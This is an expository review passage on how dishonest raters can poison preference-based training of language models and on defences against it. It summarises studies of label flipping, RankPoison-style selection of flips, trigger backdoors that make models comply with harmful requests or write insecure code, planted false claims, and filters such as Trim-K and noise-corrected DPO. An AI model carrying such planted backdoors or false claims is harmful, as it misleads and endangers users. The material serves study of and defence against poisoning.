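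All the training in the paper used small open models. The team also tried similar prompts on stronger models, including GPT-5, which sometimes produced the false statement. A rater could therefore get such a statement to reward, but the test does not show how far the votes would change a larger model. The experiments covered only one round of preference tuning, whereas companies retrain repeatedly, which could weaken the planted claim or let a persistent rater reinforce it. The planted votes also went into training unfiltered, but a real provider might discard them, for example because one account sent hundreds of odd, near-identical prompts. Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test such safeguards and contacted major providers about the problem.

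### Choosing which labels to reverse

A paid annotator usually can't write prompts and only labels pairs of answers that the developer supplies. Reversing labels at random provides a useful baseline for measuring what deliberately choosing which labels to reverse adds.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) provides that comparison. It trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with two billion, on HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, after randomly swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers for the smaller model, while the larger model required 33%. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a similar figure. In the earlier worked example, where 80% of honest raters prefer answer A, about 22% of raters would have to flip to halve the gap.

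At a 50% swap rate the labels contain no information, yet the trained model's scores tended to rise with the length of the answer. A developer therefore can't conclude from a reward model's consistent rankings that its labels were informative.

Deliberately chosen flips can have a much larger effect than random ones. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) assumed a rater who knows the comparisons in the dataset and can reverse a limited number of them to raise or lower the ranking of one target outcome. They tested the hardest cases, raising the outcome that an honestly trained reward model ranked lowest or lowering the one it ranked highest. They measured success by the share of other outcomes that the target ended up above when raised, or below when lowered.

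For a reward model built on LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, reversing 0.3% of the labels was enough for complete success in both directions. The dataset had 30,000 question-and-answer comparisons about harmfulness, so this was roughly 90 labels. The other settings in the study held up better:

- On Amazon product reviews, 1% of the labels gave 60–70% success and 5% gave complete success.
- In three simulated robot tasks, raising a target with 10% of the labels gave about 90% success in one task and just over 50% in the other two.
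- In Atari video games, 5% of the labels gave close to 50% success.

Wu and colleagues attribute the weakness of the language-model setting to its data. The comparisons covered a limited set of prompts and answers, so many of them contained the same answer or a near copy. Reversing the labels on those comparisons changed nearly all the evidence the reward model had about that answer. A dataset with little repetition might have been much harder to corrupt. The language-model result also rests on a single training run, while the other experiments used five.

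The rater would not need advanced mathematics, because in the study simple rules that reverse the comparisons most similar to the target often worked as well as or better than methods that calculate each label's influence. The reward model's accuracy on other comparisons hardly fell. Several defences designed for ordinary classification made little difference in the language-model case, although one cut the attack's success rate on the Amazon data from 100% to between 40% and 60%.

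This experiment tested only the reward model, but users interact with the chatbot that a developer trains with it. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that a corrupted comparison's effect on that chatbot is less direct and harder to predict.

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) traced the effect of reversed labels through the reward model to the finished chatbot. They wanted to make LLaMA-7B give longer answers, which cost more because providers usually charge by the token (a word or piece of a word). Their method, RankPoison, selected comparisons in which the shorter answer had won, the two answers were about equally safe, and the difference in length was large. It reversed 5% of the labels in a safety dataset of about 330,000 comparisons.

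The resulting model gave a longer answer than the honestly trained one on 73% of prompts, and its average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens. When the team instead flipped 5% of the labels at random from all the comparisons that a shorter answer had won, the figure was 57%, close to the roughly 50% expected from two equally wordy models. Choosing the flips carefully also made the damage less visible, since harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9% with chosen flips and to 13.7% with random ones. RankPoison beat random flipping at every tested share of flipped labels from 3% to 20%, but not at 1%.

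The same approach also worked for a feature other than length, increasing the frequency of exclamation marks from 1.7% to 76% with the same 5% of labels. When the team took the standard precaution of removing the 5% of training examples that the reward model fitted worst, the share of longer answers fell only to 65%, and harmful answers increased to 12%.

RankPoison searched the entire dataset for the labels to flip, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation. An annotator who labels only 5% of the data could not pick out the most damaging pairs this way. Even if they reversed every label they handled in which the shorter answer deserved to win, they would corrupt less than 5% of the total. The 73% figure therefore applies to an attacker inside the company or the firm that supplies its labels, or to a large group of annotators with a shared plan.

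### The fewest flips that impose a chosen reward

RankPoison used rules of thumb to choose which labels to flip. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) asked how few flips could produce the same reward model.

They assume, as the median method does, that the reward is a weighted sum of n features. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to N comparisons then means matching n totals, one for each feature. Each total is the sum of the votes, with each vote multiplied by the difference between the two answers on that feature. Any two sets of votes with the same totals produce the same reward model, so a dishonest rater can look for the set that takes the least effort.

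If length is the only feature, one flip on a pair that differs by 200 words moves the total as far as ten flips on pairs that differ by 20 words, so a rater who wants longer answers can replace the ten flips with one.

In general the problem is:

minimise the sum of |ζ| over all comparisons, subject to Φζ = Φ(θ_A − θ_O)

Here θ_O lists the probability, under honest feedback, that the first answer wins each comparison, and θ_A lists the same probabilities after an existing attack. ζ lists the changes the rater actually makes, which must keep every probability between 0 and 1. The matrix Φ has a column for each comparison and a row for each feature, and each entry is the difference between the two answers on that feature. A standard optimisation program can solve the problem exactly.

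The number of flips that can be saved depends on how far the comparisons outnumber the features. When there are many more comparisons than features, many sets of votes share the same totals, and some of them are likely to require few flips. In simulations, savings appeared once there were about five comparisons per feature. Adding features never lowers the minimum number of flips and may raise it. Extra features had the opposite effect on the median method.

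Kusaka and colleagues then applied their method to RankPoison's 5% of flips and trained three language models by DPO. Results depended on the size of the dataset:

- With 3,820 comparisons, fewer than the number of features, the method saved nothing.
- With about 74,000 comparisons, it needed 8–13% fewer flips, and for two of the three models answers grew about as much as before. For the third they grew more.
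- With about 161,000 comparisons, it needed 20–30% fewer flips, but answers grew less in all three models. In the smallest, the increase in length halved, from 55% to 27%.

The corrupted share therefore fell from 5% to between 3.5% and 4.6%, though this made the attack somewhat less effective. That is a modest gain for someone who has the whole dataset, a solver and knowledge of the reward model's features. The theory also assumes that the rater can adjust the chance of each vote in fractions and that the developer finds the best-fitting reward exactly. In practice, labels are all or nothing and the features change during training. The useful part for developers is probably the warning that collecting more comparisons without making the reward model richer gives a dishonest rater more ways to reach the same result.

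### Rewriting the data

Someone who controls the text of the training data can also plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. An annotator who only labels fixed pairs can't add a trigger, but an outside data supplier could, and users who write their own prompts control part of that text.

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, mostly by DPO. In one set of tests, they altered 3% of the comparisons so that the preferred answer mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration whenever the trigger appeared. Averaged over the four subjects, the rate of these mentions rose by less than one percentage point in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the most vulnerable. Size did not reliably predict vulnerability, since larger models were easier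 to corrupt in one family and harder in another.

A backdoor's effect on a model can depend heavily on the trigger phrase. With Llama-3-8B, the Tesla backdoor raised mentions of Tesla by only 6 points under the standard trigger, but by 94 points under a different phrase. Backdoor effects also spread to triggers that had not been planted. After training on false preferences attached to the years 2024 and 2025, two models became much less helpful when a prompt gave either of those years, and also when it gave 2026 or 2027.

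Fu and colleagues also varied the corrupted share from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly in a straight line. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, the fitted line gives a mention rate of 0.06% with no planted data, 0.25% when the corrupted share is 1%, and about 4.5% when it is 3%. Each extra percentage point multiplies the rate by about four, so most of the increase comes from the last few points. This suggests that a tiny share has little effect, although Fu and colleagues take the result as evidence that it can change a model substantially.

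The choice of training method made some difference. Ordinary DPO had an average attack score of 30.0. A variant designed for noisy labels reduced it only to 28.6, while one designed to limit overfitting reduced it to 22.7. The small effect of the noisy-label variant fits an observation in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* that research on robustness typically assumes random corruption, whereas a dishonest rater picks the comparisons that matter most.

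### Corruption at more than one stage

Each stage of training may use data from a different supplier. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone corrupts several stages. They used four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In the first stage, they replaced some refusals in the example answers with harmful replies. In the preference stage, they reversed the labels on comparisons that contained the trigger.

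Honest preference tuning hid the first-stage backdoor almost completely. In the smallest model, corrupting up to 4% of the refusals had no visible effect after honest DPO. Corrupting only the DPO comparisons worked 93% of the time when 1.5% were corrupted and every time at 2%. Corrupting 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the comparisons also worked every time, so a few planted examples at the first stage made the later false labels more effective. The paper treats this combination as a better use of the same 1.5% total, but the two percentages refer to different datasets, and 0.5% of the refusals is only about 22 examples.

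When training used a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, neither kind of corruption had much effect alone. Reversing as many as 5% of the reward model's comparisons had almost no effect unless the first stage was also corrupted. Corrupting both succeeded in the larger models but not in the smallest. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that testing one stage at a time can make a training process look much safer than it is.

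The same results are fairly reassuring about raters who can only give feedback. They cannot access the first stage, and the successful combinations used the same trigger at both stages, as one person or a coordinated team would. When the two stages used different triggers, as two strangers would, the effects did not reinforce each other, and with a separate reward model they almost vanished. A DPO stage with honest feedback in the middle of a three-stage process also largely suppressed a backdoor from the first stage, but a backdoor planted during DPO survived into the reinforcement learning that followed.

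Preference feedback therefore seems to affect the chatbot more strongly and directly under DPO than through a separate reward model. A plausible reason, given by Wang and colleagues, is that a false label affects the chatbot only indirectly when it is first used to train a reward model. This extra step does not always protect the chatbot, since RankPoison's flipped labels also went through a reward model and still changed the length of most answers.

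### Why the corrupted shares differ

| Experiment | What the dishonest rater controls | Goal | Corrupted share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilel and colleagues, invented animals | Own prompts and votes | One false claim | 10% | Model favours the claim on 51–65% of questions, up from 5% |
| Hilel and colleagues, code | Own prompts and votes | One insecure habit | 10% | Flaw in 60% of programs |
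| *Aligning to Illusions* | Nothing: flips are random | None | 16–33% | Average reward gap halves |
| Wu and colleagues, language model | Choice of labels | Move one answer | 0.3% | Complete success in the reward model |
| Wang and colleagues | Choice of labels | Longer answers | 5% | Longer answers on 73% of prompts |
| Kusaka and colleagues | Choice of labels, with a solver | Longer answers | 3.5–4.6% | Longer answers, though sometimes by less |
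| Fu and colleagues | Text of prompts and answers | A name after a trigger | 3% | Mentions rise by 1 to 82 points |
| Sanderson and colleagues, DPO only | Triggers and labels | Harmful replies after a trigger | 1.5% | 93% success in the smallest model |
| Sanderson and colleagues, reward model only | Triggers and labels | Harmful replies after a trigger | 5% | Almost none |

The results in the last column measure different outcomes. For Wu and colleagues, complete success means a change in a reward model's ranking, while Wang and colleagues' 73% describes text that a finished chatbot wrote. A small share in the table can therefore reflect an easier test as well as a more effective rater.

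Narrow goals take less false feedback than broad ones. Changing one answer took about 90 labels, whereas making a model wordier in general took about 16,500. Length varies in almost every comparison, so the false votes for longer answers had to outweigh honest votes throughout the dataset. Very few comparisons were relevant to the single answer, and the rater could reverse most of those.

A trigger makes the goal even narrower. No honest rater uses the trigger phrase, so the planted comparisons are the only feedback the model gets on prompts that contain it, even if they make up just 1.5% of the whole dataset. The invented animals were similar, since no honest user in the simulated data had voted on them, and so was the earlier example of the rare disease.

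Real products may be better protected where honest users vote on the same subject. If the training data had included thumbs-down votes from people who saw a false headline about the Federal Reserve, those votes would have countered the planted ones to some extent. *LLM Hypnosis* did not test how much this would help. It would probably help least with the insecure code, because few users would vote against a working program for leaving out a security check, whereas many would notice a false report of a stock market crash.

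## Experiments with training methods that resist dishonest raters

A developer cannot count on honest votes to outweigh false ones on every subject. Robust training is meant to produce nearly the same system even when some of the feedback is misleading. Some of the methods researchers have tried discard suspicious votes, or every vote from a suspicious rater. Others keep all the votes and correct for the share that the developer expects to be false, or limit how far any one comparison can move the model. Most of these methods worked against the kind of lie they were designed for, but several did worse than ordinary training against another kind.

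### Filtering votes and filtering people

In 2022 Meta opened a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States and planned to keep improving it with data from their conversations. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, warned that some users might not care enough to give useful feedback and others might be hostile. Crowdworkers who reviewed a sample of the conversations judged 31% of users' messages to be poor, for example because they were off topic or made no sense. They considered 42% of those, or about 13% of all users' messages, rude or inappropriate.

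Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, built a benchmark called SafetyMix to study how a chatbot could learn from users when some of them are trolls. The task was to train a small language model to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from users. This is easier than learning which of two answers people prefer, because each message has a correct label. The messages were real but the users were simulated. Each run had 200 training messages, labelled by roughly 20 users with about ten messages each. Half of the users were trolls. In the main setting, trolls mislabelled 80% of their messages, which made about 40% of all labels false.

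Ju and colleagues used cross-validation to look for false labels. They split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and compared its predictions with the users' labels in the part left out. Item removal discards each label that disagrees with the prediction. User-level filtering discards all labels from any user whose labels disagree too often. A combined method removes the worst users and then the suspicious labels of those who remain.

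The experiments also included a softer score that combines evidence about a label with evidence about the user who gave it. Each label first gets a score between 0 and 1, the probability that the cross-validation model assigns to it. The method then averages this score with the mean score of the same user's other labels. With equal weights, a label that scores 0.9 from a user whose other labels average 0.3 ends up at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. A developer who discards everything below 0.7 would drop this label despite its high individual score.

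The table shows the final model's error rate on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. The rate gives safe and unsafe messages equal weight, so guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

| Training method | No trolls | Trolls flip 80% of labels | Trolls mark everything safe | Trolls submit only unsafe text, marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
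| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Soft user score | 4% | 15% | 17% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of trolls' false labels | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

In the main setting, the combined method removed most of the damage from trolls, cutting the error from 31% to 12%. Perfect knowledge would have cut it to 8%. Removing whole users was less effective than removing single labels because it also discarded the fifth of the trolls' labels that were correct, and with only 200 messages, the model needed those labels.

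In the last column, where trolls submitted only unsafe text and marked it as safe, every filter increased the error, from 21% to between 28% and 38%. The text was subtle, with few obvious insults, and Ju and colleagues point out that the training data had no correctly labelled examples of this kind. A cross-validation model that has seen such text only with a "safe" label will predict "safe", which agrees with the trolls' label. That cannot be the whole explanation, because removing suspicious users produced the highest error even though everything it removed came from trolls.

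Trolls like these are realistic. The rater in *LLM Hypnosis* who praised claims about invented animals had the same advantage. No honest user had voted on those animals, so a filter that relies on other people's votes would have nothing to compare the rater's feedback with.

Ju and colleagues also tried their methods on 527 messages from 81 BlenderBot 3 conversations. Three crowdworkers had rated each message. The soft user score identified poor messages more accurately than a score based on each message alone, which suggests that real people who write one bad message tend to write others. This test measured only how well the method found bad messages. The users had not labelled anything, and the team did not train a new chatbot on the filtered data.

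### Filtering with outside knowledge

Outside knowledge of what a good answer looks like might help where honest votes are missing. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for such knowledge inside reward models. They trained models with one and three billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons, mostly about safety. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of components, each ideally corresponding to one recognisable idea. GPT-4o rated how relevant the most promising components were to safety, and the team kept 32.

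The team then scored each comparison by how much more strongly the preferred answer activated the "safe" components than the rejected one did. When they removed a small number of the lowest-scoring comparisons and retrained the reward model, it did better on a safety benchmark.

This is encouraging for a developer who knows which quality to protect, but nobody had planted false votes in the data for that test. The method also still depends on the votes, because GPT-4o judged only whether a component was relevant to safety, and the votes determined whether it counted as safe or unsafe. If most votes on some kind of harmful text were false, the method could learn to treat that text as safe. An attacker could also use the method's ranking to choose which labels to falsify. When Shi and colleagues reversed the labels on the highest-scoring comparisons, the reward model's safety score fell sharply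 while its score on ordinary chat hardly changed.

### Learning from consistent trolls

Cross-validation assumes that honest users outnumber trolls, or at least agree with one another more than trolls do. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, dropped this assumption by borrowing a method from essay marking, where several graders score each essay and some are stricter than others. Several users label each message, and a statistical technique called latent class analysis sorts the messages into two groups by their pattern of labels while estimating how often each user labels messages in each group "safe". The method ignores the text of the messages, so it needs far less computing power than cross-validation.

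The method works because a person who is reliably wrong is as informative as one who is reliably right. When a user is equally accurate on both groups of messages, their label carries a weight of ln(a/(1 − a)), where a is their accuracy. A user who is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.9, and one who is wrong 95% of the time has a weight of −2.9, so the method reverses that user's labels. But someone who answers at random 95% of the time and honestly otherwise is right 52.5% of the time, which gives a weight of only 0.1. About 29 such users would have to agree to match one who is right 95% of the time.

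Ilagan tested latent class analysis on 200 messages, each labelled by five of 50 simulated users. In the most extreme case, 90% of users were trolls who flipped 95% of their labels. A majority vote among five users would be right only about 2% of the time, but latent class analysis recovered the true labels with high accuracy. When the same number of trolls labelled at random, the method was very inaccurate and sometimes did worse than a majority vote.

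The method can separate the messages into two groups but cannot identify which group is safe, because perfect liars produce a mirror image of the data that honest users produce. Ilagan therefore assumed that most messages are safe, which was true of the test data and should be true of any decent chatbot's output. A similar assumption would not work for comparisons between two answers shown in random order, because the first answer is better about half the time. The developer would need some comparisons with known results to tell the honest users from the liars.

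The redundancy also meant that Ilagan's design needed 1,000 labels for 200 messages, five times as many as SafetyMix used. On a real chatbot, it would require showing one user's conversation to several others, which raises privacy concerns that Ilagan acknowledges.

### Testing users with two unequal models

*Users as Annotators*, whose method gives more weight to users who tend to prefer the better of two models, needs only one person's vote on each prompt. Each vote tests the user as well as the answers. The paper assumes that a user picks the stronger model's answer with this probability:

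1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Here μ is the probability that a careful user would prefer the stronger model's answer, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who votes at random to 1 for someone who always pays attention. With μ = 0.74, a careful user would pick the stronger model in about 37 of 50 votes, and a random voter in about 25. Chance typically shifts these totals by three or four, so 50 votes are usually enough to tell the two apart.

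The developer must get μ from another source, because users' choices alone don't determine it. If users pick the stronger model 60% of the time, they may be careful people judging two similar models (μ = 0.6, η = 1) or careless people judging very different ones (μ = 1, η = 0.2). *Users as Annotators* suggests having experts label a few dozen examples to estimate μ.

The experiments simulated 400 users with 50 comparisons each. A reward model supplied the careful votes and random choices supplied the careless ones. The method ranked users by estimated attentiveness, kept the top 80% and trained a seven-billion-parameter model on their votes by DPO. The benefit depended on the gap between the two models that wrote the answers:

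| Careful users prefer the stronger model | Win rate over the starting model, all users | After filtering | With perfect knowledge of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% of the time | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% of the time | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% of the time (equal models) | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering did nothing when the two models were equally good, because careful and careless users then look the same. Using an unequal pair also has a drawback, because users have to read the weak answers that the developer shows for the test.

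The worst of the simulated users were careless, not hostile. A user who reversed every vote would pick the stronger model only about 13 times in 50. The formula cannot represent such a user, because η cannot fall below zero, but they would rank at the bottom and the filter would drop them. A user who lied on only five of their 50 comparisons would still pick the stronger model about 35 times, compared with 37 for an honest user. Any threshold that excluded such users would also exclude many honest ones. Ordinary users are also unlikely to give anywhere near 50 votes.

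### Correcting for an assumed flip rate

If a developer cannot tell which votes are false, knowing how many are false may be enough. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each vote has the same known chance, ε, of being flipped. Training normally reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's preferences fit the votes. Their method replaces the loss for each vote with:

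[(1 − ε) × loss for the vote as recorded − ε × loss for the reversed vote] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips, this equals the loss the honest vote would have produced. For a single pair of answers, the correction changes the share of votes from q to (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). In the example from the first section, 80% of honest raters preferred answer A, and when a fifth of raters flipped their votes, A's share fell to 68%. The corrected share is (0.68 − 0.2)/0.6, or 80%.

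An older method, conservative DPO, treats each vote as partly a vote for the other answer. With the same ε, it would learn a share of about 61% in this example, which is closer to 50% but doesn't recover the honest result. In tests on film-review text and on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons with added random flips, Chowdhury and colleagues found that their correction performed better than both ordinary and conservative DPO.

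They also prove a limit on the remaining error, for models in which only the weights on a fixed list of d features change. With n comparisons, the error is at most proportional to:

1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n)

A flip rate of 30% multiplies the limit by 2.5, so the developer needs about six times as many comparisons to regain the same accuracy. At 45% the multiplier is 10, and the developer needs a hundred times as many.

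Choosing the wrong ε can distort the learned reward. If everyone is honest but the developer assumes that 20% of votes are flipped, the correction turns A's 80% share into 100%. The best-fitting reward gap is then infinite, and the model learns to be certain that A is better even though a fifth of the votes went against it. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts votes left out of training, but those votes may contain the same lies.

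The assumption that lies are random matters just as much. If the dishonest fifth of raters always vote for B, A's share is 64%, and the correction raises it only to 73%. The result is worse where liars have concentrated on one subject and won a majority there. The correction strengthens whichever side is ahead, so with ε set to 30%, it raises a false majority of 60% to 75%.

### Limiting the effect of each comparison

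Two papers by Yang, Xu and Lai study deliberately chosen flips of preference labels, one from the attacker's side and one from the defender's. Both analyze log-linear DPO, in which the model scores an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features and training changes only the weights.

Suppose the model currently gives an honest vote a probability p. In training, that vote pulls the weights towards the preferred answer's features with strength 1 − p. If someone flips the vote, it pulls in the opposite direction with strength p, so the total change is 1 whatever p is. When p is 0.9, for example, the pull changes from 0.1 one way to 0.9 the other. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* proves the general result that a flip shifts the gradient (the direction and strength of the pull on the weights) by the penalty strength β times the difference between the two answers' features,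 whatever the model has learned so far.

An attacker can therefore calculate each flip's effect before training begins and look for a set of flips whose effects add up to the desired change. Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard in general, but the paper describes a method that picks flips one at a time and can come close.

The developer can do the same calculation to measure how much damage flipping a vote could do. This does not require knowing whether anyone has flipped it, because the size of the shift does not depend on which answer won. Yang and colleagues use this measurement in a method called Trim-K, which removes the K comparisons with the largest possible effect, without trying to identify false votes, and trains on the rest. A softer version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight.

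Their guarantee covers every possible set of up to K flips among N comparisons, including sets chosen by someone who knows the defence. Let δ be the largest possible effect among the comparisons that remain. The average gradient then differs from the one that the full honest dataset would produce by at most:

(sum of the K largest effects + Kδ)/N + Kδ/(N − K)

The first term limits the error from discarding honest data, and the second limits the effect of flips that remain after trimming. Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons, K is 10, the ten largest effects are 2 each and all the others are 0.5. The remaining flips can shift the gradient by at most about 0.005, but discarding the ten comparisons can shift it by up to 0.025, for a total of 0.03. With no defence, ten flips could shift it by at most 0.02. The guarantee therefore limits the damage but does not show that trimming is better than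 doing nothing. Yang and colleagues say their bounds do not rank one method above another.

Yang and colleagues tested the methods on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset drawn from Reddit. They flipped 30% of the comparisons in three ways: at random, by choosing the flips with the largest effect, and in a targeted pattern that pushed the model towards the opposite of what it would have learned. They set both versions of Trim-K and the correction by Chowdhury and colleagues to the true share of flipped comparisons. The table shows how far each trained model's choices diverged from those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on honest data, where 0 means no difference.

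| Training method | No flips | Random flips | Largest-effect flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft version of Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| DPO with a penalty for moving | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with the same penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
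| DPO designed for changing populations | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

The correction by Chowdhury and colleagues assumes that flips are random. It was by far the best method against random flips but the worst against targeted ones, where it left the model almost four times as far from the honest result as no defence did. This fits the arithmetic above, in which the correction strengthens a false majority.

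Trim-K did very well when the attacker flipped exactly the comparisons that Trim-K removes. The targeted attacker chose flips for their direction as well as their size, and Trim-K discarded only 42% of them. It did slightly worse than ordinary DPO against this attacker because it discarded a lot of honest data and kept most of the flipped comparisons.

The methods that helped against targeted flips kept the model close to its starting weights. Adding a penalty for moving away from those weights reduced the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and combining the penalty with trimming reduced it to 0.118. The best result, 0.103, came from a method that other researchers had designed for cases where the people who use a system differ from those who rated it. Its divergence was about 0.1 in every column, including the one with no flips. These methods make the model learn less from all raters, so they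 limit what it learns from honest feedback even when nobody attacks.

### The cost when few people lie

A developer who uses Trim-K must choose K without knowing how many votes are false. When Yang and colleagues removed 30% of the data from a set with no flipped votes, the divergence was 0.018 with full trimming and 0.007 with the softer version. These divergences are small, but trimming protects against only some attacks.

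Trim-K with the penalty is less useful against smaller attacks. In further tests on three datasets, with a different measure of divergence, the team varied the share of targeted flips. At 5%, ordinary DPO ended up 0.010 to 0.015 from the honest result, while Trim-K with the penalty ended up 0.024 to 0.039 from it, so the defence did more harm than the attack. At 10%, the two were about equal on one dataset, and ordinary DPO was still closer to the honest result on the other two. Trim-K with the penalty was clearly better on all three only at 20% and above.

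Most of the planted-feedback experiments in the previous section needed 10% or less, which is in the range where this defence does at least as much harm as good. But the measure of divergence averages over all kinds of prompts, so it would barely change if a model learned one false claim and was otherwise normal. These tests are therefore informative about attempts to change a model's overall preferences, but provide little evidence about narrower attempts.

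The team also tried to choose K from data. With 20% of votes flipped, they tested seven values of K and kept the one whose model came closest to a model trained on honest data. The chosen K was large enough for the guarantee to apply in only 15 of 36 cases. The best K for trimming without the penalty was usually zero. Choosing K would be harder still for a developer under attack, who would have no model trained on honest data to compare against.

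In all the main tests, the model was a list of 384 weights applied to fixed numerical summaries of the text. In a full language model, these summaries change during training, so the effect of flipping a comparison also changes and the ranking of comparisons goes out of date. Yang and colleagues have no guarantee for this case, but they tested it with a small neural network. Trim-K with the penalty still did better than the penalty alone, and recalculating the ranking every 500 steps reduced the divergence a little further, from 0.115 to 0.106.

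### Guarantees for a known corrupted share

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, allow for an even more powerful attacker, who can inspect the whole dataset and then change both the votes and the answers in a share ε of the comparisons. Their method has three steps:

1. Fit the reward weights, set aside the share ε of comparisons that fit worst, and fit again to the rest. Repeat until the fit stops improving.
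2. Mark out a range of reward weights that remain plausible given that a share ε of the data may be false.
3. Train the system to do well under the least favourable weights in that range, a form of caution that the median method also uses.

The last two steps are unnecessary if the comparisons vary widely in every feature. In that case, the trained system's reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount roughly proportional to ε, the corrupted share. Two weaker conditions require good data mainly about what the best system would do. Under these, the limit on the shortfall is proportional to the square root or the fourth root of ε, so reducing the corrupted share to a sixteenth cuts the limit only to a quarter or a half, respectively.

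These results show that a developer can limit the damage from lies without knowing which votes are false, but the limits are loose. The square-root version also grows with d^(3/2), where d is the number of features. With 1,000 features and 1% of the data corrupted, d^(3/2)√ε is over 3,000, while the largest possible reward for a single answer in this model is about 32. Unless the other constants are very small, such a limit is too loose to be useful. Mandal and colleagues assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features, and have tested their methods only in preliminary simulations of a simple grid world. They describe a test on language models as interesting but challenging future work.

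The condition on variety also explains why lies about a narrow subject are hard to stop. The theorem for widely varied comparisons requires even the least-covered feature to have a coverage score at least five times the share of corrupted comparisons. If one comparison in a thousand concerns a rare disease, a dataset in which 1% of comparisons may be false cannot meet this requirement. The attacker could control every vote on the disease, and the votes that fit worst might then be the honest ones. SafetyMix's trolls exploited the same weakness when they supplied all the subtle unsafe text.

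### Unknown shares and raters who adapt

Latent class analysis estimates each user's reliability from the labels themselves, but most other methods need a prior estimate of how much feedback is false, whether as a flip rate, a number of comparisons to remove or a threshold for dropping users. If the estimate is too low, the guarantees from Yang and colleagues and from Mandal and colleagues no longer apply. If it is too high, the developer discards honest feedback, perhaps first from minorities and organised users whose sincere votes differ from the rest.

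A developer can estimate the share of careless votes from repeated questions or from expert checks on a random sample. Neither method helps much with deliberate lies about a rare subject. If one vote in a thousand is false, a sample of 500 votes has about a 61% chance of containing no false votes, and experts may not recognise one that does appear.

Once raters know how a filter works, they can also build up a good record before they lie, or spread their lies over many accounts. Ju and colleagues did not test either tactic. Their trolls followed fixed rules, and they trained each model only once. They note that errors might build up or correct themselves if a chatbot kept learning from its users, but they did not study which would happen.

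The mathematical guarantees hold even if an attacker studies the data and the defence before choosing what to corrupt. But they cover only a fixed dataset and a single round of training. When a product retrains every few hours, as Cursor's Composer can, a persistent user can repeatedly check whether a false signal worked and try a different one.

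## Tests of obfuscation tools against the systems that profile users

Search engines, advertising networks and video sites also learn continuously from their users' behaviour. Since 2006, users have had obfuscation tools that run in the browser and hide their real searches, clicks or page visits among decoys. Companies can try to recognise and discard the decoys, much as a chatbot developer tries to filter out false votes.

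People use obfuscation tools to hide their own interests, to spoil the data that a company collects about everyone, or to make a protest visible. The same result can serve one purpose and fail another. Howe and Nissenbaum, in *Engineering Privacy and Protest* (2017), consider an advertising network that notices someone's fake clicks and then ignores all of that person's clicks. The network can no longer use clicks to profile them, so they have hidden their interests, but its data about everyone else is as good as before. To spoil that data, they would need fake clicks that pass as real, whereas a protester may want the fake clicks to be noticed.

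### Decoy searches

Howe and Nissenbaum's older tool, TrackMeNot, is a Firefox extension that sends decoy searches, by default about ten an hour. It starts with phrases from news feeds and popular searches, then gradually replaces them with phrases from search results pages, including those for the user's real searches, so the decoys drift towards the user's interests. It can also send bursts of related searches and click on some of the results, avoiding ads. TrackMeNot cannot disguise a name or phone number that someone types into a search box, and it does not hide the user's IP address.

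In 2010 Peddinti and Saxena, in *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*, tested whether a search engine could tell TrackMeNot's decoy searches from a user's real ones. They used logs that AOL released in 2006, covering three months of searches by about 650,000 people. They chose 60 people with varied habits and replayed each person's last month of searches through a browser running TrackMeNot. The first two months served as the history that a search engine would already have.

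They then trained standard classifiers on each person's earlier searches and on 42,334 decoys from a separate copy of TrackMeNot that had run for a week. The classifiers used only the words of each search, because adding its time made them less accurate. On average, they identified 48.88% of the real searches and mistook only 0.02% of the decoys for real ones.

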